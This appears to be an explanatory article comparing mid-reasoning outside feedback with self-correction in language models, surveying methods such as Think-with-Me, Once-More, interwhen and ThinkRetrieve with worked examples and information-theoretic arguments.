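# Inserting outside feedback into a language model's reasoning, compared with self-correction

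## What the two approaches are

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before answering, and this writing is called its reasoning trace. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reasoning models have become mainstream since January 2025 and do substantially better on hard mathematics, coding and science tasks.

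A language model's reasoning can go wrong partway. One remedy is self-correction, in which the model checks its own work, either while it reasons or after it answers. The other is to give the model outside feedback, for example from a person or a second model. Some systems insert this feedback into the reasoning before the model has finished it.

### How inserted text changes what follows

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To choose the next token it takes in its whole context, meaning the question and all the text so far, and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to follow. The program picks one, appends it to the context and runs the computation again. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Model Scaling*, write the rule as

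y_j = LM(x, y_1, …, y_{j−1})

where x is the question and y_j is the j-th token of the response. A reasoning model applies this rule in two stages. It writes reasoning tokens r_1 to r_k, and then it writes the answer with those tokens in its context. The trace can be long: OpenAI, in its guide for developers, puts it at anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem.

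A wrong number in the trace therefore stays in the context while the model computes every later token. For the same reason, an outsider can intervene without retraining the model. If a program halts the model after r_k and appends a comment f, the model computes its next token from x, r_1 to r_k and f. Only the input changes, not the weights, which are the numbers fixed in training. The model may not act on the comment, since that depends on what training has taught it to do with such text.

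Whether a model rejects a wrong claim also depends on how the text is labelled. Chat systems mark each part of the context with a role, such as the user's message, the model's own thought or a tool's output. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong claim in a model's own thought and asked the model to audit its work. In other runs, they repeated the same claim as a user message, a tool response or an entry in a memory block. They tested 12 pairings of a model with a type of problem. With an outside label, the share of cases in which the model explicitly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the gain was significant in ten pairings. Llama-3.3-70B never flagged the planted arithmetic errors in its own thought, but flagged 87% of them when they reappeared in the memory block.

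Those results come from only 30 trials per condition, and the runs with an outside label contained a second copy of the claim, which the baseline did not. Part of the increase came from setting the claim apart, whatever the label, according to a control that used plain brackets and tags instead of roles. The effect was also smaller in the two models trained for reasoning. One of them, gpt-oss-20B, already flagged 77% of the errors in its own thought, and no label improved on that significantly. The results also measure how often models openly rejected the claim, not how often they answered correctly, and models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. Still, it seems that a model can treat the same sentence differently depending on who appears to have written it.

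### Where feedback comes from and when it arrives

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave the name intrinsic self-correction to a model's revision of its own work using only its own abilities. External feedback is a comment or signal from outside the model, which can come from a person, another model, a tool such as a calculator, or a known answer. Oracle feedback comes from someone or something with access to the correct answer. It is used mostly in experiments, since someone who already has the answer has little reason to ask the model.

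Discussions of self-correction often run the source of feedback together with its timing. Pan, Saxon and colleagues, in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of correction methods, treat them as separate questions. On timing they distinguish feedback that changes the model in training, feedback during generation and feedback on finished output. The difference from training is one of persistence. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a message telling a model that its third step has an error and that it should divide by 2, not 4. Such a message redirects the work on one problem and leaves the model unchanged for the next. Leaving training aside, these are the combinations:

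| Source | During the reasoning | After the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | It writes "wait" and rechecks a step before going on | It rereads its finished solution and revises it |
| Another model | It comments on the steps so far | It reviews the finished solution |
| A person | They stop the model and add a comment | They reply to the answer with a correction |
| A tool | A calculator or search result comes back between two stretches of reasoning | Running the finished program produces an error message |
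| A known answer | Someone with the worked solution marks a wrong step as it appears | A program checks the answer against the key and asks for another try |

Mid-generation feedback, which means inserting outside comments into unfinished reasoning, covers the left-hand column below the first row. Post-hoc feedback covers the right-hand column. An experiment that compares a person's comment during the reasoning with a model's review of its own finished answer changes both the source and the timing of the feedback, so any difference in results could come from either or both.

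Some methods fit either column. In REFINER, a 2023 method, a second model comments on equations. Pan and colleagues list it under post-hoc correction, while *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies it as correction during generation. Both classifications make sense, because the equation is complete when the comment arrives but is only a step towards the answer.

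### One problem, four treatments

A bakery bakes 6 trays of 24 rolls. It sells 18 rolls at the counter and divides the rest equally among 9 cafés, each of which already has 5 rolls. How many rolls does each café end up with? Suppose a model reasons like this:

1. 6 × 24 = 144 rolls baked.
2. 144 − 18 = 126 rolls left for the cafés.
3. 126 ÷ 9 = 16 rolls for each café.
4. 16 + 5 = 21 rolls at each café.

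The third step is wrong. Dividing 126 by 9 gives 14, so the answer should be 19. (The 16 is what comes of dividing the 144 rolls from step 1.)

If nobody corrects the error, the model carries the 16 into step 4 and answers 21. In self-review after the answer, the model is asked to check its solution. It may fix step 3, but it may also approve the 21 or introduce an error into a correct step. In self-reflection during reasoning, the model checks its work without being asked. Just after step 3, it writes something like "wait, 9 × 16 is 144" and divides again before going on. To insert a comment, a program stops the model at a pause point, here the end of step 3. An evaluator, the person or model reading the trace, adds "step 3 is wrong, check the division", and the model resumes with those words in its context.

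Feedback given right after a faulty third step keeps the model from building a fourth step on it. But the evaluator has less to judge by, because there is no final answer yet to check against the question. The model might also have caught the error on its own a line later.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

Correcting the bakery sum involves noticing that something is wrong, finding the error in step 3 and fixing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) defines these as tasks that researchers can score separately. In detection, a model is given a problem and a solution and judges whether the solution is correct. In localization, it identifies the first wrong step of an incorrect solution. In correction, it produces a new solution whose answer matches the true one. Outside feedback can take over some of this work. If the feedback is "That isn't right", the model still has to find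 the error and fix it. "Look at step 3" also gives the error's location, and "step 3 should be 14" leaves the model only the final addition.

Early work in the field largely showed which of these tasks models were bad at. In *Self-Refine* (March 2023), Madaan, Tandon and colleagues had a single model write a draft, comment on it and revise it using the comments, for up to four rounds and with no additional training. Scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average over seven tasks. The gains were largest on tasks where quality is a matter of degree. In dialogue, for example, evaluators preferred GPT-4's revised responses 75% of the time and its first drafts 25% of the time. Scores in mathematics barely changed, with GPT-4 going from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5 staying at 64.1%.

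Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the model's failure to notice its errors. In 94% of the mathematics cases, ChatGPT's feedback on its own work was that "everything looks good", which left it nothing to revise. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain on mathematics grew to more than five points.

A month later, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023), in *REFINER*, used a separate model, the critic, to comment on the first model's reasoning. They trained the critic on deliberately corrupted reasoning steps, each paired with a description of the fault. For a word problem, the critic reads the equation the first model has written and returns a comment such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". It comments on steps rather than final outputs so that the feedback is closer to the source of the mistake. After training, a person can also take the critic's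 place. Adding the critic to GPT-3.5, without retraining GPT-3.5, raised its accuracy on one set of word problems from 67.1% to 70.6%. This gain is modest, but it isolates the critic's effect better than the larger gains in the same paper, where the model writing the equations had also learned from feedback in training.

In the autumn of 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that language models struggled to correct their own reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately whether models could find errors and whether they could fix them. They collected 2,186 reasoning traces on five tasks, such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects, and marked the first wrong step in each trace that had one. In one example, a model alphabetizing four words drops "hypochlorite" at its fourth step.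 The best model, GPT-4, found the first error, or recognized that there was none, in only 53% of cases. Human annotators without special expertise agreed almost perfectly with one another on four of the five tasks. When Tyen and colleagues supplied the true location of the error, performance improved on all five. They concluded that the bottleneck was finding errors rather than fixing them.

Li's later tests of three models, on 500 school arithmetic problems each, complicate that account. GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 27% of them, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% and corrected 29%. A model can evidently reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without identifying its mistake. The detection scores cover only wrong solutions, so a model that flagged every solution as wrong would have scored 100%.

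Li also gave each model its own guess about where the error lay as a hint. The correction rate fell to 15% for GPT-3.5 and 13% for Claude. The paper concludes that such hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek rose from 5 corrections in 30 to 8, though that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion. A poor guess may lead the model to change a correct step, such as the subtraction in step 2 of the bakery problem.

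More specific feedback helps, though perhaps not by much. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o-mini retried problems it had got wrong. It fixed 16.9% of them when told only that its answer was incorrect, and 19.9% when a trained detector also flagged the most suspect words. The model was told about the error in both conditions, so the gain of three percentage points measures the benefit of knowing roughly where the error was. For most of these problems, the main obstacle must have been something other than locating the error, presumably correcting it.

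Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, that models located their errors more reliably when they wrote one complete thought at a time than when they wrote ordinary running text. When an oracle had confirmed that the reasoning was wrong, the method improved self-correction by 15–31%. These findings suggest checking which of the three tasks the model performed itself in any correction method, since in much of what is called self-correction, something other than the model noticed the error.

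### Why the choice matters for oversight

The timing of a correction hardly matters in a word problem, because a wrong 21 does no harm before somebody fixes it. Timing matters more when a model's conclusions lead to actions, such as running a command or sending a message. A person who can correct the reasoning while it is under way can fix a mistake before the model acts on it. The written trace is also the most accessible thing to correct. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, describes the strategies that models learn in training as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

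Editing the trace is an imperfect way to correct a model, however. Chen and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which the stated reasoning often did not faithfully reflect the computation behind the answer, so a person may correct a sentence that had little effect on the answer. In many products, the person cannot read the trace at all. OpenAI, for example, bills developers for reasoning tokens but does not return the raw text through its API.

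Pan and colleagues observe that human feedback is costly and that people cannot give it instantly. A trace of tens of thousands of tokens is also a lot to read while the model is paused. This is one reason to replace the human evaluator with a second language model, called a model proxy. Wang and colleagues designed their method to accept feedback from either a person or a model proxy.

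## How reasoning is paused and feedback inserted

Think-with-Me, a method from Wang and colleagues, pauses a reasoning model whenever it writes a transition word such as "wait" or "but", so that an evaluator can comment. Other methods from 2026 interrupt the model at different moments or insert something other than a comment.

### The Think-with-Me loop

In plain pseudocode, the procedure for one question looks like this:

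```
trace = empty
comments = 0

repeat:
    the model continues from (question + trace) until it writes
        a transition word or the end-of-reasoning marker
    add the new text to trace

    if the model wrote the end-of-reasoning marker:
        leave the loop
    if comments = 10:
        add the end-of-reasoning marker to trace
        leave the loop

    comment = evaluator(question, trace)
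    add (opening tag + comment + closing tag) to trace
    comments = comments + 1

the model writes its answer from (question + trace)
```

The published algorithm tests the count slightly differently and would let an eleventh comment through, but Wang and colleagues set the limit at ten.

The evaluator sees the question and the trace but has no answer key. It applies two criteria. Rationality means that the steps are logically valid, with none missing or wrong, that the knowledge in them agrees with common sense, and that the approach is workable. Completeness means that the reasoning has reached an answer, both in substance and in the required format. The two criteria give four possible states, and the instructions pair with them most naturally as follows:

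| | Answer reached | No answer yet |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | Stop | Continue |
| Faulty reasoning | Refine the reasoning, with a suggestion | Redirect the reasoning, with a suggestion |

If the evaluator misses an error in a trace that has reached an answer, it will classify the reasoning as sound and complete and signal the model to stop. This could be worse than giving no feedback, because the model might have detected the error if it had continued reasoning.

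In most of the experiments, the evaluator is a model standing in for a person. This model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, is about ten times the size of the reasoning model it evaluates. A person can do the same job by pressing one of four buttons and optionally typing a suggestion. Either way, the program puts the comment between two special tags so that the reasoning model can tell it apart from its own reasoning. Chen and colleagues' results on planted errors suggest that this kind of labelling matters.

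The signal to stop is also only a comment. In a simplified version of the method, the comment for complete reasoning is a request to write the end-of-reasoning marker right away, but the model may not comply. The program forces an end only when the ten comments have run out. With the model proxy, the model ended its own reasoning in 73% to 96% of cases, depending on the test.

### The bakery sum with two pauses

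Suppose the model writes the first three steps of the bakery problem, including the wrong division 126 ÷ 9 = 16, and then begins a sentence about the 5 rolls each café already has. If that sentence starts with "But", the program stops the model right after that word. The evaluator finds a wrong step and no final answer, so it writes "Step 3 is wrong, check the division". The trace then ends with "But" followed by the tagged comment, and the model resumes from there. It divides again, gets 14, adds 5 and reaches 19.

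The model may then write "Wait" to recheck. The program pauses it a second time, and the evaluator finds sound steps and an answer, so its feedback is an instruction to stop reasoning. The model writes the end-of-reasoning marker and answers 19, having used two of the ten comments allowed.

If the model had gone from step 3 to step 4 and on to its answer without a transition word, the program would not have stopped it, and the answer would have been 21. This reliance on transition words is a limitation. On GSM8K, a set of similar school arithmetic problems, the model proxy made an average of 0.79 comments per problem, so some solutions must have received none.

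Wang and colleagues print two traces from actual runs. In one, the model has to find the size of an archery class of between 30 and 50 students, where neither the number of students nor that number plus two can be split into equal groups. The model had worked out that the number must be prime. When it then wrote "But", the program stopped it, and the evaluator commented that the reasoning was sound but unfinished. The model went on to the right answer, 41. The original model, working alone, rambled for several pages and answered 35. The difference is hard to attribute to the comment, because the successful trace already contained the key idea by then.

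The other trace concerns the value of 1 raised to a very large power. The evaluator judged that the reasoning was making no progress and advised the model to use the fact that 1 to any power is 1. This advice nearly gives the answer, although the evaluator's instructions were to assess the reasoning and leave the answer to the model. When the evaluator is a much larger model, some of the benefit may come from its knowledge of mathematics rather than from good criticism.

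### Why transition words

The choice of transition words came from an analysis of reasoning traces by Wang and colleagues, who had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B solve 200 questions of varying difficulty from MATH500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Linking words were among the most frequent words in the traces, with "so" appearing 6,407 times, "but" 2,358 times and "wait" 2,014 times. They interpret words like "so" and "therefore" as closing a step, and "wait", "but" and "alternatively" as opening a new round of checking or exploring. A pause at a word that opens a new round should therefore come after a finished piece of reasoning, which is easier to judge than an incomplete step.

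They base this reading on the finding that transition words appeared in typical phrases, such as "wait" followed by "check" or "maybe", in over 90% of cases. The test was lenient, since pairing "wait" with "if" or "not" also counted as typical. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) also treats these words as borders between chunks of reasoning, but proposes preventing the model from writing them so that it finishes sooner.

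Wang and colleagues then tested whether continuing to reason after a transition word helps. They sampled 16 traces per question, kept the questions that had produced both right and wrong final answers, and cut each trace at its transition words. A second model, given the correct answer and a reference solution, judged whether the right answer had already appeared before each cut. Further reasoning improved final accuracy when the right answer had not yet appeared, but reduced accuracy when it had, a failure they call overshoot. Heavy use of transition words was also associated with lower accuracy. The same trends appeared on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

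This finding is partly true by construction, because further reasoning can only hurt a trace that already contains the right answer and can only help one that doesn't. The analysis also provides evidence that models lose correct answers often enough to matter. The division between the two groups of traces is imprecise, because the judging model could count a trace as containing the right answer if it was merely close to the reference solution and likely to reach it.

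*Oops, Wait* (2026) makes a similar distinction using probabilities, sorting each "wait" by whether it comes before or after the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, the word tends to introduce a new consideration ("Wait, but in this case"), and after it, a double-check ("Wait, but let me double-check"). Because the word is the same in both places, a program can use it to decide when to pause but not whether the model should continue. In the trace analysis, the judging model could settle that question by looking at the answer, but in use the evaluator has no answer and must go by whether the reasoning seems sound.

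A program can also use these pause points without outside feedback. *ThinkBrake* (2025) describes a method called DEER, which interrupts the model at transition words and has it give a trial answer. If the model's confidence in that answer passes a threshold, the program ends the reasoning. Otherwise it discards the trial answer and lets the model resume. DEER can keep the model from overthinking and abandoning a correct answer, but it relies on the model's own confidence and cannot point out a mistake.

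Wang and colleagues report that pausing at transition words gave higher accuracy than pausing after every sentence, at every blank line, or every 256 tokens.

### Training the model to respond to comments

To make the model respond reliably to tagged comments, Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen2.5-7B, with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO, the model produces a group of outputs for the same question, eight in this case, and a formula gives each one a reward. Training then makes the model more likely to produce outputs that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce those that scored below it. The size of the push for output i is its advantage:

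A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in the output receives the same advantage. The method limits how much a single update can change the model, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the original model. Training changes only a small set of added weights.

Normally a model produces each output in one go. Here each output runs through the pauses, so that it consists of a stretch of reasoning, a comment, another stretch of reasoning, another comment and so on. The model thus practises under the conditions it will meet in use. The reward comes at the end and has three parts:

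r = r_correct + r_format + r_length

The first part of the reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the output has the required format, with tagged feedback inside the reasoning. An output with no pauses would seem not to earn this second point, which encourages the model to write at least one transition word.

The length part compares an output with the shortest and longest in its group:

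b = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct output receives b. A wrong output receives b or 0, whichever is lower.

In a group whose outputs run from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens, an output of 1,500 tokens has b = 0.5 − 500/2,000 = 0.25. If its answer is correct, the length reward is 0.25, and with the right format the total is 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 2.25. If the answer is wrong, the length reward is 0 and the total is 1. An output of 2,500 tokens has b = −0.25 and loses that amount whether it is right or wrong. Wrong answers therefore get no reward for being short but are still penalized for being long. Giving up early is also a poor strategy, because among outputs with the right format, even the longest correct one gets 1.5, while a wrong one gets at most 1.

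With only four outputs in the group, all in the right format, the rewards and advantages might be:

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens, correct | 2.50 | +1.12 |
| 1,500 tokens, correct | 2.25 | +0.82 |
| 1,500 tokens, wrong | 1.00 | −0.67 |
| 3,000 tokens, wrong | 0.50 | −1.27 |

The reward does not depend on whether the model followed the comments, so a model that ignores a bad comment and gets the right answer earns more than one that follows it and gets the wrong answer. Wang and colleagues hope this teaches the model to discount harmful feedback, but they acknowledge the method has no explicit way to correct a mistaken evaluator.

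### Other triggers and other evaluators

If the pause depends on the model's choice of words, the evaluator will miss errors that the model states smoothly. *Once-More* (Gao, Ng and Wang, 2026) instead uses the probabilities of the model's tokens. After each unit of text, such as a sentence, an equation or a block of code, it computes the perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model was when choosing the unit's tokens. If perplexity is above a threshold, a verifier reads the unit and either accepts it or rejects it with feedback. The threshold sends roughly the most uncertain quarter of units to the verifier, and the rest stand without review. In the bakery problem, step 3 would probably be checked if the model had given 14 and 16 similar probabilities.

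The published formula for perplexity seems to contain a slip. Gao and colleagues describe the measure as close to 1 when one token dominates and higher when several compete. For the K most likely tokens, with probabilities q_1 to q_K, they give it as

exp( (1/K) × sum of −log q_i )

With K = 5 and unweighted logarithms, probabilities of 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give a perplexity of about 40, while five probabilities of 0.2 give 5, so the confident case scores higher. Weighting each logarithm by its probability gives about 1.25 and 5 instead, which fits the paper's description and its data, in which wrong answers had higher perplexity than right ones. Whatever the exact formula, a confident error does not raise perplexity and can escape the check, as the paper acknowledges.

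In the main experiments, the same model wrote and verified the text. Once-More was therefore a form of self-correction, though a program decided when the model had to check itself. The models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the units came from the written solution rather than a separate reasoning trace. Once-More raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 26.7% to 36.7%, compared with 28.8% for Self-Refine, which works on finished drafts. The exam has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to three more problems solved per run, averaged over three runs.

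A small model improved much more with a stronger outside verifier than by verifying its own reasoning. Qwen3-4B scored 13.3% alone, 16.7% when it verified its own units, and 33.3% when Qwen3-14B verified them. The timing was the same with both verifiers, so most of the improvement must have come from using the stronger one. Gao and colleagues also varied the length of the units. Accuracy held steady for units of up to four sentences, dropped at 32 sentences, and at 128 was close to the model's accuracy without correction.

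For some tasks an ordinary program can serve as the evaluator. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *SafeInferCom*, apply this to plans for robots, where a formal checker can test whether a sequence of actions is permissible and reaches the goal. Their system pauses at "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm", much like Think-with-Me. Because the checker cannot read loose reasoning, the model first writes out, on a temporary side branch, the plan that its reasoning implies so far. The system then discards the branch and acts on the checker's verdict:

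- If the plan is valid, the system ends the reasoning and returns that plan.
- If the plan is safe but does not yet reach the goal, the model continues with no comment.
- If the plan breaks a rule, the system inserts a diagnosis that draws on details such as the first failing step.
- If violations persist, it has the model plan again.

Xu and colleagues report that pausing the model's reasoning to insert feedback raised planning success and corrected errors faster than letting the model run without interruption. Revising the finished plan as well raised success further, and the combination used fewer tokens than revision alone.

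*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the waiting. On puzzles, the system starts a check after every 40 paragraph breaks. A forked copy of the model extracts whatever the checker needs, such as the moves made so far in a maze, while the original keeps reasoning. Checking therefore adds almost no time when the reasoning is correct. The system interrupts the original only if the checker finds a violation, then deletes everything written since the fork and resumes from there with the checker's feedback. In tasks where the model uses tools, however, the system holds back any action that would change a record until the check is done.

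One of their experiments tested timing directly by giving two systems the same checkers and the same number of attempts. One system checked its reasoning along the way, and the other checked only finished answers. With up to four attempts, the system that checked along the way solved 97.9% of mazes, compared with 88.8% for the other, 85.3% of map puzzles, compared with 74.8%, and 76.5% of a set of coding problems, compared with 64.0%. Because the feedback came from the same source, these gaps are good evidence that early feedback itself helps, at least where a program can check the intermediate steps.

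In Bhat and colleagues' headline result, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score on simulated telecom support tasks rose from 32% to 88%. Checkers derived from the written company policy alone raised it only to 42%. The rest of the gain came after the researchers added rules based on past failures and a check that the model had carried out all the actions the request called for.

### Inserting something other than a comment

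*ThinkRetrieve* (Singh, Ghosal et al., 2026) inserts a solved example instead of a criticism. When the model tries to finish reasoning, the system asks it for a provisional answer, then searches a bank of 309,609 solved problems for the closest match to the question and that answer together. The system adds the example to the trace with a short prompt to check again in light of it, and the model resumes. For models that do not stop by themselves, the system inserts examples at a fixed interval. The cycle repeats until the model has used up its token budget.

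In this design, the example shows how a similar problem works, but nobody judges the model's reasoning. The model still has to notice, locate and repair its own error. In one case from MATH500, a model calculated a probability of 1/6. It confirmed that answer when prompted to think again, but reached the correct answer, 1/3, after seeing an example that involved a similar point about counting.

Singh and colleagues compared the method with making the model continue whenever it tried to stop. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME was 22.2% with plain continuation and 35.6% with retrieved examples. Placing three relevant examples before the reasoning began gave 23.3%, so the examples helped little unless they were inserted during the reasoning. Inserting random examples during the reasoning gave 27.8%. A fair part of the gain therefore appears to have come from the interruption or from seeing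 any worked solution, and the rest from the example's relevance. Larger models gained less. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each improved by just over two points, which is less than one problem out of 30.

They also counted how often the method helped and hurt. For Qwen3-4B on MATH500, with a budget of 12,000 tokens, retrieval turned a failure into a success on 26.5% of problems and a success into a failure on 2.0%. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size is hard to reconcile with their main results. In this count, plain continuation failed on at least 15.5% of problems at every budget, yet elsewhere they report its best accuracy on the same test as 93.7%, a failure rate of 6.3%.

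Singh and colleagues note that a solved example with a similar structure but one crucial difference can also make the model settle confidently on a wrong answer. For instance, if the bank returned a problem in which the cafés start with no rolls, the model might copy its method and leave out the final 5. Every test also used a bank of examples from the same subject as the questions, and such a bank may not exist for less standard problems.

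When the verifier rejects a unit, Once-More inserts a comment and also changes how the model chooses tokens. Gao and colleagues observe that a model's output may acknowledge feedback and then repeat the same mistake, because the same words remain the most likely. On the second attempt, their program therefore lowers the probability of the tokens from the first attempt, especially those chosen with the least confidence, and distributes the difference among the alternatives.

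Suppose that at the end of step 3 the model gives 16 a probability of 0.6, 14 a probability of 0.3 and 12 a probability of 0.1, the same as on its first try. If the program halves the probability of 16, it frees up 0.3. Dividing this between 14 and 12 in proportion to their probabilities raises them to 0.525 and 0.175, which makes 14 the most likely choice. The program does not use the fact that 14 is right, and would have promoted 12 in the same way if the model had given it a higher probability than 14. The comment carries the information about the error. The results are consistent with these separate roles. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-14B scored 33.3% with the comment alone, 30.3% with suppression alone and 36.7% with both.

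### Ending the reasoning

The five designs also differ in who or what decides that the model has reasoned enough.

| Design | Trigger | Source | What goes in | What ends the process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think-with-Me, Wang and colleagues | Transition word | Person or larger model | Verdict and suggestion | The model, often on advice, or the limit of ten comments |
| ThinkRetrieve, Singh and colleagues | The model tries to finish, or a fixed interval passes | Bank of solved problems | Worked example | The token budget runs out |
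| Once-More, Gao and colleagues | High perplexity | The same model or another verifier | Comment, plus lower odds for the rejected tokens | The model finishes its solution |
| interwhen, Bhat and colleagues | Scheduled check finds a violation | Program | Description of the violation | An answer passes the checks, or five corrections fail |
| SafeInferCom, Xu and colleagues | Transition word or end of reasoning | Formal plan checker | Diagnosis of the failing step | The checker finds a valid plan |

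Systems differ in what they do when the model runs out of attempts. Think-with-Me forces the model to answer from whatever reasoning it has, even if a step was marked wrong in the last comment, while interwhen returns "No solution". Forcing an answer suits a mathematics test, where a blank and a wrong answer both score zero, but a refusal is usually safer when the answer leads to an action. In Once-More, if a rewritten unit fails again, the program goes back to the last accepted point and tries from there, but Gao and colleagues warn that an error far back in the text can trap it in a loop of regeneration.

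Stopping early is safest when the evaluator can verify the result. A formal checker that approves a robot's plan has tested it against every rule in the task description, so further reasoning can't make the plan more valid and might break it. Xu and colleagues note that this approval doesn't cover rules missing from the description, or failures in how the robot perceives its surroundings and carries out the plan.

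## Theory: what a second look can and cannot add

Wang and colleagues use information theory to support Think-with-Me, with a short proposition that outside feedback reduces a model's uncertainty about the answer. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses the same theory to argue that a model cannot reduce its uncertainty by reviewing its own work. Even together, the two claims fall short of proving that outside feedback beats self-correction, mainly because the mathematics assumes a reader with unlimited time to think.

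### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If a reader gives each possible answer t the probability p(t), its uncertainty about the answer T is

H(T) = −sum of p(t) log₂ p(t)

Suppose a reader of the bakery problem has narrowed the answer down to 19 or 21 and finds them equally likely. The entropy of the reader's belief about the answer is 1 bit. It would be 0 if the reader were certain of either number.

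The conditional entropy H(T | C) is the average uncertainty that remains once the reader knows C, which here means the question and the reasoning so far. Mutual information is the average fall in uncertainty when the reader also learns something else, such as a comment F:

I(T; F | C) = H(T | C) − H(T | C, F)

Suppose an evaluator names one of the two answers and is right 80% of the time. An ideal reader who knows this will give the named answer a probability of 80%. That reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, so the comment provided 0.28 bits of information.

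Mutual information is never negative, and the proposition from Wang and colleagues follows directly:

H(T | C, F) ≤ H(T | C)

The two sides are equal only if the comment adds nothing relevant to the answer beyond what is already in C. Wang and colleagues argue that their feedback points towards the answer and so makes the left side strictly smaller, although they print the inequality backwards when making this claim. They add that a less uncertain model will spend less time rechecking. That may be true, but it is a claim about model behaviour that the proposition does not establish.

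### The argument against self-review

Tao and colleagues claim that without external information, a model that revises its earlier answer cannot reduce its uncertainty about the right one. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. When it revises, the model has only the question, its earlier answer and its own weights.
2. It produces the revision from these and from the random choices involved in picking tokens, which have no connection to the right answer.
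3. Processing data cannot increase what the data reveal about something else.
4. The revision therefore reveals nothing about the right answer that the question, the earlier answer and the weights did not.
5. The model had already extracted everything that these reveal.
6. Revising therefore cannot bring the model closer to the right answer.

The third line is the data processing inequality, a theorem that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) write as I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, where t is any function applied to the data X. The fourth line follows from the first three. The fifth is an extra assumption that the conclusion needs, because a model that had overlooked something in the question could find it on a second reading.

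The experiment by Tao and colleagues gives a reason to doubt the argument that revision cannot improve an answer without new information. People who revised their answers under the same rules as the models, also without new information, improved. Something else must explain why the models did worse.

### Measuring a revision in bits

Tao and colleagues define the information gain from a revision as the mutual information between the right answer and the revised one, given the question and the previous answer. They interpret a negative gain as movement away from the right answer. Since mutual information cannot be negative, the negative gains they report must be a property of their estimator. They run the model ten times at each stage, take p to be the share of runs that give the right answer, and compute

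gain = log₂(p after revision / p before revision)

If five of ten first answers are right and eight of ten revised answers are, the gain is log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. If the number of right answers instead falls from eight to five, the gain is about −0.68 bits.

This quantity is a reduction in cross-entropy, which is lower when the model gives the right answer more probability. Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are, regardless of which answer is right. A model that moves all its probability to a wrong answer reduces its entropy to zero, but its cross-entropy becomes infinite. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure only rescales the change in the probability of the right answer, so it adds no evidence beyond the accuracy figures. They use it to put different tasks on one scale. For example, doubling the squared error of predicted film ratings counts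 as −0.5 bits.

By the same measure, feedback can help on average and still mislead in a particular case. When the evaluator in the earlier example is right, the ideal reader's probability for the right answer rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.68 bits. When the evaluator is wrong, the probability falls to 0.2, a loss of 1.32 bits. The average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28 bits, which equals the mutual information.

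That average also depends on the reader knowing how reliable the evaluator is. Suppose the evaluator is right 60% of the time, but the reader treats it as right 80% of the time. The average becomes 0.6 × 0.68 − 0.4 × 1.32 = −0.12 bits, so the comments do harm. An ideal reader would discount them and gain 0.03 bits. A real model may trust its evaluator too much or too little, and the proposition guarantees nothing in that case.

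### Which feedback is new

Taken strictly, the theory implies that outside feedback cannot reduce uncertainty about the answer to a mathematics problem any more than self-review can. The answer to the bakery problem, for example, follows from the question, so an ideal reader has no uncertainty about it. The proposition is only useful here if it refers to the uncertainty of a reader who has not yet worked out the answer. But such a reader could also learn something by working further on its own, so the argument against self-review no longer holds.

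Wang and colleagues say that Think-with-Me's model proxy judges the reasoning "without consulting other external materials", so its comments come from the question, the trace and its own weights. If the proxy were a copy of the reasoning model, it would have the same information as self-review, and the data processing inequality would apply equally to both. The actual proxy is a much larger model, and its weights may contain facts that the smaller one lacks, such as a physical constant needed for a science question. School arithmetic requires few facts, so the proxy's advantage there must come mostly from reasoning better or making different mistakes. These benefits are real, but they come from better computation, which the proposition does not cover.

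Feedback is new in the strict sense when it depends on something the question does not determine. Suppose the bakery's owner wanted to know how many rolls to deliver to each café (14) but asked how many each café would end up with. The owner can point out the mistake, but a model could not discover it however many times it rechecked the sum.

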